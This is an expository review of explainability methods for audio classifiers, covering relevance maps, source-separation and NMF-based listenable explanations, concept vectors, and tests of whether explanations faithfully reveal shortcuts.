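Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, tested relevance propagation more thoroughly. They created AudioMNIST, a dataset of 30,000 recordings in which 60 people (12 women and 48 men) say each digit from zero to nine 50 times. They trained networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's sex, from either a spectrogram or the waveform. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test set, and for recognising sex they used equal numbers of women and men.

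| Input | Digit | Speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Waveform | 92.5% | 91.7% |

*Average accuracy on AudioMNIST.*

The maps for the spectrogram networks differed between the two tasks, even for the same recording. For digits, the relevant areas varied by digit, but the researchers found it hard to link them to particular speech sounds. For the speaker's sex, most of the relevance was at low frequencies. This suggested the network used the fundamental frequency, heard as the voice's pitch, and the harmonics just above it.

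The researchers then tested that guess. They stretched the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 and compressed that of the women's by 0.66, so that each sex's pitch roughly matched the other's. The network's accuracy fell to 20.3%, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so it labelled about four in five speakers as the opposite sex. This supports the guess much more strongly than a fall to 50% would have, because the network made the predicted mistakes, as the ballroom system did when it labelled sped-up cha chas as tango.

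However, stretching the whole frequency axis shifts the resonances of the vocal tract as well as the pitch, and both differ between men and women. The result shows that the network relies on how sound is arranged along the frequency axis, but it doesn't separate the effects of pitch and resonance. Changing one while keeping the other fixed would do that.

#### Deleting parts of the waveform

The waveform networks needed another kind of check because a relevance map of a waveform is hard to read. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows one as 8,000 coloured dots, one for each sample in a second of sound, so a single cycle of a 100 Hz voice spans about 80 dots. Becker and colleagues mainly noticed that the relevant samples tended to be loud.

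They therefore set part of each signal to zero, choosing the samples at random, by loudness or by relevance. Zeroing 1% of the signal lowered the digit network's accuracy from 92.5% to 92% for random samples, 85% for the loudest samples and 77% for the most relevant ones.

Sundararajan and colleagues distrust tests of this kind because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the network. Deleting the loudest samples also leaves unnatural gaps, so comparing the last two figures partly answers this objection. The difference of about eight points suggests that the relevance scores contain some information about the network beyond loudness. But deleting the loudest samples, which requires no knowledge of the network, had about half the effect of deleting the most relevant ones.

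The network that classified speakers by sex kept its accuracy until about 60% of the samples, chosen at random, were set to zero. Becker and colleagues suggest that the waveform networks mainly rely on the overall outline of the signal, which survives when the zeroed samples are evenly scattered. They left testing this to later work.

The maps gave no relevance to the zeros the researchers added before and after each word to make the recordings equally long. Becker and colleagues found this "intuitively plausible", but if they used the usual product of value and weight, a zero input gets zero relevance by construction. The amount of padding shows how long the word lasted, which could help to identify a digit, and the map could not show whether the network used that information.

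#### Turning waveform scores into frequencies

A later method, from *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023), makes waveform networks easier to interpret by adding a step before the network that converts the signal into frequencies and back. This doesn't change the network's answers, but it lets us trace relevance back to the frequencies. The paper uses the method to compare two classifiers of speaker sex, one trained on waveforms and the other on frequency strengths, across 3,000 recordings.

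*FreqRISE* (2024) needs only the network's outputs, not access to its internals. It removes random sets of frequencies from each recording 10,000 times and uses the outputs to estimate how much each frequency matters. Its designers expected the cues to a speaker's sex to lie in particular frequencies, and the cues to a spoken digit to lie in both the frequencies and their order in time.

### Sorting thousands of maps

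A shortcut that affects only some recordings is easy to miss, because nobody can inspect thousands of relevance maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this problem for images with *spectral relevance analysis*. They computed a relevance map for each image, shrank the maps to the same size and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. A person then needed to inspect only the groups that were clearly separate from the others.

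The older classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it was on the source tag. The procedure also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips that the researchers had added to make the pictures square, because these were usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing how the strips were filled in strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had not noticed this shortcut when they earlier looked through maps of all 20 classes by eye.

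*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the procedure by scoring each class on how clearly its maps separate into groups, so that people can decide which classes to inspect first. A separate group warrants inspection but doesn't prove a fault, since a model may have several legitimate ways of recognising the same thing. For instance, it can recognise ships by their sails or by their wheelhouse.

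The procedure should carry over best to confounders that always occupy the same place in a spectrogram, such as a hum at one frequency or silence at the start of a file. A cough can occur at any moment, so two maps that both highlight a cough may look quite different unless the researcher first lines up the maps or averages them over time.

### Faulty machines

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to identify a definite shortcut from an attribution map. The study examined a network that detects faults in 14 types of machine after training only on recordings of normal operation. Occlusion, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, all highlighted mostly low and middle frequencies. As the researchers point out, these frequencies also contained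 most of the sound energy. Integrated gradients assigned almost no importance to the quiet background, as expected with its baseline of zero.

Buck and colleagues also retrained the network after removing each fifth of the frequency range in turn. Without the band from 6,400 to 8,000 Hz, the average AUC on the development machines rose from 73.5% to 76.8%, with a large improvement for a toy train. For a valve, removing 1,600 to 3,200 Hz helped. The researchers suggest that these bands contain noise that had impaired the network's performance.

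That would make the noise a possible confounder, but the evidence is weak. On the evaluation set, which has different machines, removing the top band lowered the AUC from 72% to 69%. Since the researchers retrained the network each time, the scores don't show what the original network used the band for. Establishing a shortcut would require identifying the noise and adding it to recordings of healthy machines, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari. The suspicion came from removing the bands, since the maps had mostly highlighted other regions.

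### Reading a spectrogram is not like reading a photograph

A highlighted patch of spectrogram is harder to judge than a highlighted tag in a photograph of a horse, partly because sounds overlap. In a photograph, an object in front usually hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object. In a recording, a singer, a guitar and a hum can all put energy into the same spectrogram cell, but the attribution map gives that cell a single score. A single note also spreads over many cells, because its harmonics lie far apart on the frequency axis. Covering a square block may therefore remove parts of several instruments without completely removing any of them.

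Phase makes overlapping sources harder to separate. Each cell of the original frequency analysis has a strength and a *phase*, which is the position of the wave within its cycle. Most spectrograms keep only the strength. If two sources each contribute a wave of strength 1 to a cell, the combined strength is 2 when their peaks coincide and 0 when the peaks of one fall on the troughs of the other. The cell's strength therefore isn't enough to determine how much came from each source. To play back a highlighted region, researchers also need phase, which they must take from the original recording or estimate.

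Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where the evidence was, a criticism Das and Hitzler (2026) make of most audio explanations in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*. If a map highlights a singer's voice, the model might be using the melody, the words, the style of singing or the singer's identity, and in genre recognition the singer's identity could be a shortcut. A map of the ballroom system might highlight the drum strokes, but so would a map of a system that recognised rhythm properly, because both depend on when the strokes occur.

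A map's usefulness therefore depends on the confounder. Hum and infrasound have their own frequencies, so relevance there would immediately look suspicious. Silence also has its own place on the map, provided that the method can assign relevance to it. Tempo and artist identity occupy the same spectrogram cells as the music that the model is supposed to use, which makes them hard to tell apart on a map. *audioLIME* (2020) addresses part of this problem by switching separated instruments and voices on and off instead of blocks of the spectrogram, so that a person can listen to the result.

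## Explanations that can be heard or named

A person who sees a bright patch at 2,000 Hz on an attribution map usually can't tell whether it comes from a singer, a violin or a hiss. Playing the patch is also hard, because many classifiers receive a mel spectrogram, which merges neighbouring frequencies and can't be turned back into the original sound. The map is also hard to describe in musicians' terms, because no single cell corresponds to a walking bass or a fugue.

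Some researchers therefore present the explanation as sound, called a *listenable explanation*, usually by playing the part of the recording said to have driven the model's answer. Others try to name the musical or acoustic property that a pattern inside the model represents.

### Switching instruments off

audioLIME fits the same kind of weighted sum as SLIME, but to mixes of separated instruments. A *source separation* program first splits the finished recording into estimated tracks, such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. Each altered copy is a mix of some of these tracks. The weights then show how much each track contributed, and a person can play the most important ones. The method can also divide each track into segments of time.

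*audioLIME* uses 100 songs to test two programs that tag music. When played only the few components with the highest weights, each tagger gave its original tag more often than when played SLIME's top components or random components with positive weights. In one example, the tag was "female vocalist" and the top three components all contained a woman's singing.

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested audioLIME on classifiers with a known fault. They trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano on mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The networks were more than 99% accurate on test mixes with the same pattern. When the drums accompanied the piano instead, accuracy fell to 12.6%, or 4.6% for networks trained on mixes that also had strings. When the networks classified these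 reversed mixes as guitar, audioLIME gave the drums the largest weight at least 99% of the time.

The figures were almost the same when the researchers used the true instrument tracks, so separation errors hardly affected this result. There were also so few tracks that they could try every combination, which avoids the instability that random sampling causes in SLIME.

But this test suited the method unusually well, because the confounder was a whole instrument that the separation programs were designed to isolate. A program that separates five kinds of instrument has no track for electrical hum, so the hum would leak into the other tracks, and audioLIME might attribute the hum's effect to the piano. The designers acknowledge that separation programs handle few types of source and can add artefacts.

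Even when an explanation identifies the right track, it may not show what the tagger uses in that track. Across 478 snippets from six hip-hop songs, the vocals contributed most to the "Hip-Hop" tag. Haunschmid and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which aspect of the voice mattered, so the tagger might just be recognising particular rappers.

### Building the explanation from sound patterns

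Street noise and household sounds don't come from a short, fixed list of instruments. For these, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which describes a spectrogram as a small set of frequency patterns that grow stronger and weaker over time:

*X* ≈ *WH*

Here *X* is the spectrogram. Each column of *W* is one frequency pattern, and the matching row of *H* gives its strength at each moment. The matrices have no negative entries, so the patterns cannot cancel each other, which tends to make them resemble separate sounds.

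Suppose a hum has a strength of 2 at low frequencies and 1 at middle ones, and a beep has a strength of 1 at middle frequencies and 3 at high ones. The hum is constant. The beep sounds at the second moment and again, twice as strongly, at the fourth.

| Frequency | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

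The middle cell at the fourth moment contains 1 from the hum and 2 from the beep, so the method gives the beep two thirds of that cell when it rebuilds the beep alone. The division is approximate for real sounds because their strengths don't simply add.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Learn a dictionary of patterns, *W*, from the training recordings.
2. Train a second network that takes the outputs of the classifier's later layers and produces the strengths, *H*.
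3. Pool each pattern's strength over time, and predict the classifier's answer from a weighted sum of the results.
4. Multiply each pattern's pooled strength by its weight for the predicted class, and keep the patterns whose product exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest.
5. Turn the kept patterns back into sound, using the original recording's phase.

The classifier and the dictionary stay fixed while the second network learns to minimise

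*L* = *L*(mimic) + α‖*X* − *WH*‖² + β‖*H*‖₁.

The first term is small when the weighted sum gives the same answer as the classifier, and the second is small when the patterns reproduce the recording. The third term keeps most strengths close to zero. α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

Parekh and colleagues tested this on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 clips of 50 everyday sounds, with a dictionary of 100 patterns. The mimic's top answer matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of the clips, or 73.3% with another pooling method. So for about a third of the clips, the weights offered to explain the classifier's answer came from a mimic that gave a different answer.

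The researchers also removed the selected patterns and measured the fall in the classifier's probability for its original answer. When they removed every pattern with at least a tenth of the top relevance, the median fall was 0.113. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. When they removed only the patterns with at least nine tenths of the top relevance, the median fall was 0.002. This small fall may mean that the classifier had enough other evidence left, or that the mimic ranked the patterns badly. The researchers warn that removing patterns can create artefacts that affect the classifier unpredictably.

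*Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) extends the approach to a third benchmark and to classifiers with built-in explanations.

### Training a decoder to select the evidence

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) drops the dictionary. Its method, L-MAC, trains a *decoder*, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's four deepest layers and produces a mask marking which cells of the ordinary spectrogram to keep. Because this spectrogram still has all its frequencies, L-MAC can turn the kept part into sound with the original phase, whatever kind of input the classifier uses.

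The decoder learns to minimise

λ₁ *C*(kept part) − λ₂ *C*(removed part) + *R*(*M*),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and *C* is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. If that probability is 0.9 for the kept part, *C* is about 0.1. If it is 0.05 for the removed part, *C* is about 3. The decoder therefore looks for a mask that preserves the answer in the kept part and destroys it in the removed part. A mask that kept the whole recording would do well on both counts, so *R* penalises large masks. The target is the classifier's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

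On mixtures of two ESC-50 sounds, the classifier repeated its original label 81% of the time when given only the part that L-MAC kept, compared with 35% for Listen to Interpret. When Paissan and colleagues mixed the clips with speech, L-MAC kept about 5% of the spectrogram. Removing that 5% lowered the score for the original answer by 0.33, while removing everything lowered it by 0.35.

L-MAC's figure drops from 81% to 42% for single sounds with background noise, like those in the decoder's training set. This may be an averaging error, since it would be odd for the method to do half as well on familiar material. Nearly every method's scores are also about half as large on single sounds, even for measures that only describe the map. For example, the complexity of integrated-gradients maps is 5.11 on single sounds and 10.22 on mixtures. If all the single-sound scores are half what they should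 be, L-MAC's correct figure would be about 84%.

High scores also mean less for a decoder than for a method like Grad-CAM, because the decoder is trained to optimise nearly the same quantities that the test measures. A mask can even create evidence by keeping a few cells of a noisy spectrogram and deleting the rest. The remaining cells could form a shape that the classifier labels as a dog's bark, even though it used something else in the full recording.

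#### A separation network as the decoder

*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) reports that L-MAC's reuse of the original phase causes audible artefacts. It replaces the spectrogram mask with part of SepFormer, a voice-separation network, which produces a waveform directly. The training objective is essentially the same. On mixtures, the kept part retained the original label 87% of the time with the preferred version, a modest improvement on L-MAC's 81%. The gap is much larger on single sounds, 91% against 42%, but the 42% is the doubtful figure discussed earlier.

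Mancini and colleagues also tried a version in which the network that makes the mask receives only the audio and nothing from the classifier's layers, so it had no access to the classifier's answer for a given recording. The classifier still gave the same answer on the part the mask kept in 82% of the mixtures. The classifier did influence this network through the training objective, but the result shows that a network can score well just by learning to isolate sounds the classifier tends to recognise. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the classifier reached a particular answer.

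#### What listeners rated

All three decoder papers report listening studies. Fifteen people compared Listen to Interpret with SLIME on street recordings from New York. They preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals and SLIME for machinery impacts, with no clear preference for the other classes. In another study with 15 people, L-MAC averaged 64 out of 100 on new mixtures and Listen to Interpret averaged 51. Nineteen people rated the SepFormer version above L-MAC, but rated the two about equal when that version received nothing from the classifier's layers.

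In each study, listeners rated how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class. This favours explanations that cleanly extract the dog from a recording labelled "dog". If the classifier had relied on a hum, an explanation that played the hum would have got a low rating. Parekh and colleagues say that whether listeners understand an explanation and whether it is faithful to the classifier need separate tests. They also chose only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible, which left out the mistakes that might have exposed a shortcut.

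The two aims can conflict. L-MAC's optional fine-tuning, which pushes the explanation towards the clean target sound, raised the average rating from 64 to about 67. But the share of mixtures whose kept part still produced the original answer fell from 81% to 70%.

An unexpected sound is often the most useful result for someone looking for shortcuts. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, warn that an explanation of a poultry disease detector can faithfully highlight ventilation noise, and they treat this as a failure of reliability. But the failure is in the detector, and the explanation is useful because it reveals that failure.

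### Representing a property and depending on it

A person can learn from a listenable explanation which sound mattered, but not which of its properties mattered. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for representations of musical or acoustic properties. One risk is confusing the claim that a model *represents* a property, meaning that someone could work out the property from its internal values, with the claim that its answer *depends* on the property.

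Suppose a hidden layer holds two numbers, one for tempo and one for whether anyone is singing, and the model's answer depends only on the tempo. A second program could detect singing perfectly from the layer, yet changing the singing number would never change the answer.

To show that a model's answer depends on an internal pattern, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to change the pattern, for example by replacing its value with the value from another recording, and check whether the answer changes more than it does after a similar change to an unrelated pattern. If it does, the answer depends on the pattern, but the pattern may not represent what its name suggests. The researcher should therefore also change the named property in the music, keep everything else the same, and check that both the pattern and the answer change.

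### Reconstructing what a layer retains

*Feature inversion* trains a second network to rebuild a classifier's input from the output of one layer. Each layer of the classifier discards some information, so anything in the reconstruction must have survived up to that layer or come from the second network's training.

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, applied this to a leading singing detector with eight layers. They trained a separate network, called an inverter, for each layer, using about 100,000 spectrogram excerpts of 1.6 seconds. If *x* is the original excerpt and *x̂* the reconstruction, each inverter minimised

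‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖Θ(*x*) − Θ(*x̂*)‖²,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Θ is the output of one of the detector's own convolutional layers. The first term alone gives blurry results. Many different excerpts produce the same layer output, and the inverter's safest guess is their average. The second term reduces the blur by also requiring the reconstruction to look similar to the detector.

The reconstructions became less accurate with depth, as expected, since one step alone reduces 4,928 numbers to 256. The inverter could still recover the timing and harmonics of the music from the output of the deepest convolutional layer, but not from that of the last fully connected layer. Mishra (2020) adds in his thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening*, that reconstructions from the deepest hidden layer had most of their energy at high frequencies for excerpts with singing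 and at low frequencies for those without.

The high frequencies in the reconstruction may reflect the training set rather than how the detector recognises singing. Suppose the deepest layer kept only the detector's decision about whether there is singing. The inverter would then produce an average singing excerpt or an average instrumental one, and any difference between those averages would appear in the reconstruction, even if the detector had never used it.

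In this method, a person names the property after looking at the reconstructions. The inversion study shows what information survives, but it did not test whether changing that information changes the detector's output. In a companion paper, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) used inversion to look for the region of the input that most influenced a prediction. This is closer to a test of dependence, but it again identifies a region, not a property.

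### Testing for a musical concept

A musicologist may want to test whether a classifier uses a particular named concept. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) does this with a network that identified 13 composers with 93% accuracy. The network's input was a piano roll, a grid showing which notes are played and when, rather than audio.

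Each of three concepts had 30 excerpts. A pianist composed the examples of Alberti bass, a left-hand pattern that plays the notes of a chord one at a time. The examples of difficult music came from pieces a publisher had ranked as hard to play, and those of counterpoint, in which several melodies run at once, came from Bach fugues.

For each concept, they ran these excerpts and a set of random ones through the network and recorded the values in its second-last layer. They then fitted a straight boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the *concept activation vector*, *v*, which points from random music towards the concept. The network's sensitivity to the concept is

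*S* = ∇*g* · *v*,

where ∇*g* is the gradient of a composer's score with respect to the layer's values. For a layer with two values, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the composer's score. Foscarin and colleagues calculated the share of each composer's excerpts with a positive *S*, using ten different random sets, and tested whether it differed reliably from one half.

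| Concept | Favoured these composers | Counted against these |
|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
| Counterpoint | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

The boundaries separated concept excerpts from random ones with more than 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that the layer represents some difference between the groups, but the difference may not be the named concept. Foscarin and colleagues note that their Alberti bass examples also have simple harmony, which might explain the surprising result for Bach. A more obvious problem is that the counterpoint examples are all by Bach. Any cue by which the network recognises Bach would help to separate them from random piano music, so a step in that direction would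 raise Bach's score.

The gradient tests dependence to a limited extent, because it describes what would happen if the layer's values changed slightly, but not if they changed more. The share of positive values also ignores their size, so a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. The researchers did not remove the concept from the layer or from the music. They could have asked their pianist to rewrite each Alberti bass as block chords, keeping the melody and harmony the same, and checked whether the network became less likely to classify the music as Mozart's.

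#### Letting the network suggest the concepts

Testing one concept at a time can miss what the network uses. Foscarin and colleagues therefore also factorised the layer's values, much as Listen to Interpret factorises a spectrogram, and asked a person to name the components. For each component, the person saw and heard the five excerpts where it was strongest and the five where it was weakest. One component that separated Chopin from Bach seemed to represent fast runs in thirds, sixths or octaves.

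Here the researchers did intervene on the network, by rebuilding the layer's values from only a few components, feeding them back in and counting how many predictions stayed the same. With only two composers, three to five components were enough to preserve the predictions as well as possible, so those predictions depend on little beyond these components as a group. The experiment doesn't show what each component contributes or whether its name is right. Some components were hard to name, and others seemed to combine two musical ideas.

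### Descriptions of single neurons

Das and Hitzler try to describe individual neurons in words. They trained one small network to recognise five GTZAN genres and another to recognise five instruments, using 57 acoustic measurements from three-second clips. Each network's last hidden layer has 32 neurons.

They first turned some of the measurements into tags. For example, a clip in the top quarter for the average frequency of its energy was tagged "Bright", and one in the bottom quarter "Dark". For each neuron, they collected the clips that produced at least 60% of its maximum response and those that produced at most 20%. A logic program then searched for a combination of tags, such as "Noisy and Soft", that covered the first group and excluded the second.

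Das and Hitzler accepted a neuron's description for further testing if at least half of the new clips that fitted it strongly activated the neuron. Nine genre neurons and ten instrument neurons passed. In the further test, seven of the genre neurons and nine of the instrument neurons responded significantly more strongly to clips that fitted their descriptions than to other clips.

The percentages come from only ten clips per neuron, so a description could pass with five activations. One description, "Loud and Smooth", passed although 30% of the clips that did not fit it also activated the neuron strongly. Two genre neurons both got "Pure and Soft", so a description does not necessarily distinguish one neuron from another.

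The tags also come from the same measurements that the networks receive as input, so some association between tags and neurons was likely from the start. It is still useful to know which combinations of tags excite a neuron. But the tags don't include the singer, the studio or the file format, so the method could describe a neuron that responds to a particular artist as "Bright and Loud" without revealing the shortcut.

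These results concern only what the neurons represent. Das and Hitzler did not switch off or alter any neuron to see whether the predicted genre or instrument changed. They could test this for the "Noisy and Soft" neuron by replacing its response to a noisy, soft clip with its typical response to other clips. If the prediction stayed the same for nearly all such clips, the description might still be accurate, but it would not explain the network's predictions. If the prediction often changed, they would still need to alter the noisiness and loudness of the recordings to show that the neuron was responding to those properties.

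## Testing whether explanations can be trusted

An explanation can expose a shortcut only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model's output depends on. People can't judge this just by looking at or listening to an explanation, because it can match what they expect even when it doesn't match what the model uses. Researchers therefore test faithfulness either by altering the parts of a recording that an explanation highlights and measuring the effect on the output, or by creating cases in which they already know the correct explanation.

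### Insertion and deletion curves

To test an explanation by altering the recording, a researcher ranks the segments from the highest attribution score to the lowest. For a *deletion curve*, the researcher removes the segments in that order and notes the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. For an *insertion curve*, the researcher starts from an empty recording and adds the segments in the same order. The output should then rise quickly if the ranking is faithful, so the area should be large.

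Suppose a singing detector outputs 0.1 for an empty recording, and segments A, B, C and D add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to that output. One explanation correctly ranks the segments A, B, C, D, while another ranks them C, A, D, B.

| Segments removed or added | Deletion, correct ranking | Deletion, wrong ranking | Insertion, correct ranking | Insertion, wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
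| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 0.525 |

The area is the average height of the curve, with straight lines between the points. The correct ranking does better on both measures.

In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) used such tests on models that transcribe speech. On OpenAI's Whisper, their own method had the best deletion score of the eight methods compared. It scored 0.45, against 0.51 for the runner-up and 0.72 for LIME (lower is better). They estimate that these scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, so the lead over the runner-up could be chance. They present their insertion and deletion curves as proxy evidence and "not as proof of full causal sufficiency". An explanation can do well on both curves even if the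 model normally uses more than the highlighted frames.

### The trouble with erased segments

Both curves depend on how a model responds to partly erased recordings, which are unlike its training data. Suppose the detector in the example doesn't use segment A in ordinary music, but removing A leaves a sudden gap that lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. The deletion curve could look the same as before, and an explanation that ranked A first would score well even though the model doesn't use A.

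Madabushi and colleagues review several remedies. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deletes the highest-ranked parts and trains the model again, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. Retraining takes a lot of computing, and the retrained model may use different cues from the original. Remove and Debias (ROAD) avoids retraining and reduces the information revealed by the mask's shape, such as the bark-shaped hole left by cutting a dog's bark out of a spectrogram. A third method, F-Fidelity, also tries to correct for unfamiliar inputs.

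Removal tests can also give a high score to an explanation that highlights a *suppressor variable*, an input that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input. For example, if one microphone records a bird and a fan and a second records only the fan, a model can subtract the second signal from the first. Its output then depends on the second microphone, so a faithful explanation should highlight that microphone's signal. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the sound of the fan predicts the bird.

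#### What to put in the gap

A researcher who removes a segment has to put something in its place. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues tested how this filler affects SLIME's explanations of a neural singing detector. They divided 1.6-second excerpts into ten segments and kept the three with the largest weights. For one instrumental excerpt, these were segments 4, 3 and 6 with zeros as the filler; 6, 9 and 1 with the excerpt's average value; and 1, 0 and 9 with random noise.

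A larger test on 1,800 excerpts from two music collections confirmed that the explanations change with the filler. Zeros and the average gave the most similar results, probably because the detector's input is scaled so that zero is the average level in the training set. The researchers used 70,000 random masks per explanation to get stable results, although ten segments allow only 1,024 different masks. Trying each of those once would have removed the random variation with much less computation.

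To choose between fillers, Mishra and colleagues made excerpts with singing in known places. They took songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks and replaced three of the ten instrumental segments with vocals. They then checked whether SLIME picked those three segments in the 656 excerpts that the detector correctly labelled as singing.

| Filler | All three segments correct | At least two correct |
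|---|---|---|
| Average value of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zeros | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Random noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Three segments picked at random | 0.8% | 18.3% |

*The last row is calculated, not measured.*

SLIME did far better than chance with every filler, but even with the best filler its answer was completely correct only about a third of the time. Some of these errors may not come from SLIME itself. The researchers point out that the spliced excerpts were unlike the detector's training data, in which voices come with accompaniment. The detector also reports only whether someone is singing at the centre of the excerpt, so it may not need all three vocal segments.

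Choosing the filler this way is risky in a test for shortcuts, because it assumes that the detector relies on the singing. If the detector relied on something else, the filler whose explanations best matched the singing could hide the fault.

### Looking for a change that the researchers made

Researchers can avoid that assumption by causing the model's output themselves. Praher, Prinz and colleagues did this with adversarial examples in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021). They began with an easier test, drawing shapes on the spectrograms of instrumental excerpts until a singing detector classified them as singing. LIME, the method SLIME adapts, correctly identified the drawings.

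For the adversarial examples, Praher and colleagues calculated much fainter alterations. They divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks and used LIME to explain the new label. If the three blocks with the largest weights explained the new label, adding only those blocks of the alteration to the original excerpt should be enough to change the label. This worked for between 21% and 53% of excerpts, depending on the direction of the change and whether the attack had altered the waveform or the spectrogram. Choosing the blocks where the alteration was strongest nearly always worked better.

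Three blocks may be too few when an alteration covers the whole spectrogram, so the researchers also looked at cases where altering one block was enough to change the label. Overall, LIME ranked that block first less than half the time. A random choice would be right one time in 20, so the explanations contained some information, but they would mislead a user more often than not.

The user would also struggle to spot an incorrect explanation from LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well its weighted sum reproduces the model's outputs on the masked copies. The scores for correct and incorrect explanations overlapped heavily, and the average was only slightly higher for the correct ones.

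This test may be too strict, because LIME explains the whole output, not just the change caused by the alteration. The detector labels an excerpt "singing" when its output exceeds 0.51. Suppose an excerpt with a voice-like violin has an output of 0.48, and a faint alteration raises it to 0.55. The violin still accounts for most of the output, so an explanation that highlights it isn't wrong, even though the altered block explains why the label changed.

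### Known locations in time

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where the position of the evidence is known. One model detected the word "little" in audiobook sentences, another counted the kicks in a sequence of ten drum hits, and a third detected speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings.

They compared three kinds of surrogate model: a linear regression like LIME's, a variant of SHAP, and a random forest, which can represent interactions between segments. Each used 3,000 altered copies per recording, with either zeros or noise as filler. They scored an explanation by its AUC, which here is the probability that a segment inside the event gets a higher importance than one outside it.

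The random forest did best on every task. For the word "little", all the methods scored close to 1. Noise worked better as filler for the drums and zeros worked better for the everyday sounds, so there may be no filler that suits every model. The samples were small, with 44 to 71 recordings per task, and included only recordings the model had classified correctly.

An annotated event may be longer than the part a model uses. A kick drum, for example, has most of its energy at the start, so an explanation that leaves out the fading end gets an unfairly low score. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

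Bolaños and colleagues also measured how far the model's output fell when they masked the most important segments. This measure ranked the explanation methods very differently. For the drums, SHAP came first on it and last on AUC. The drum model counted kicks with 97% accuracy, so it must have used them, and a method that locates them less well is probably less faithful. SHAP's high score on the masking measure may therefore come from the model's response to the gaps that masking creates. Researchers using only the masking measure, which needs no annotations, would have chosen SHAP.

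### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same model and recording. Buck and colleagues tried to determine which of four methods to trust for their network, which detects machine faults. They averaged each method's attribution scores within five frequency bands. They then set one band at a time to zero, measured how much the network's anomaly score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the averaged attribution scores. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the bands in the same order as the changes did.

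| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest and highest for a machine type |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.88 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | −0.25 to 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.75 |

Occlusion's lead is hard to interpret because the test resembles occlusion. Both set part of the spectrogram to zero and measure the change in output, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion an advantage. If the network responds strangely to zeros, occlusion and the test will be wrong in the same way. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers retrained the network for each missing band, though its formula compares outputs for the original and altered spectrograms with no reference to retraining.

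The other methods' lower scores don't prove them wrong either, since a gradient can differ from the effect of removing a whole band even if both are accurate. But the variation between machines is a practical problem. Grad-CAM ordered the bands well for a toy car but partly backwards for a toy train, and a user without the removal test would not know whether the ordering was right.

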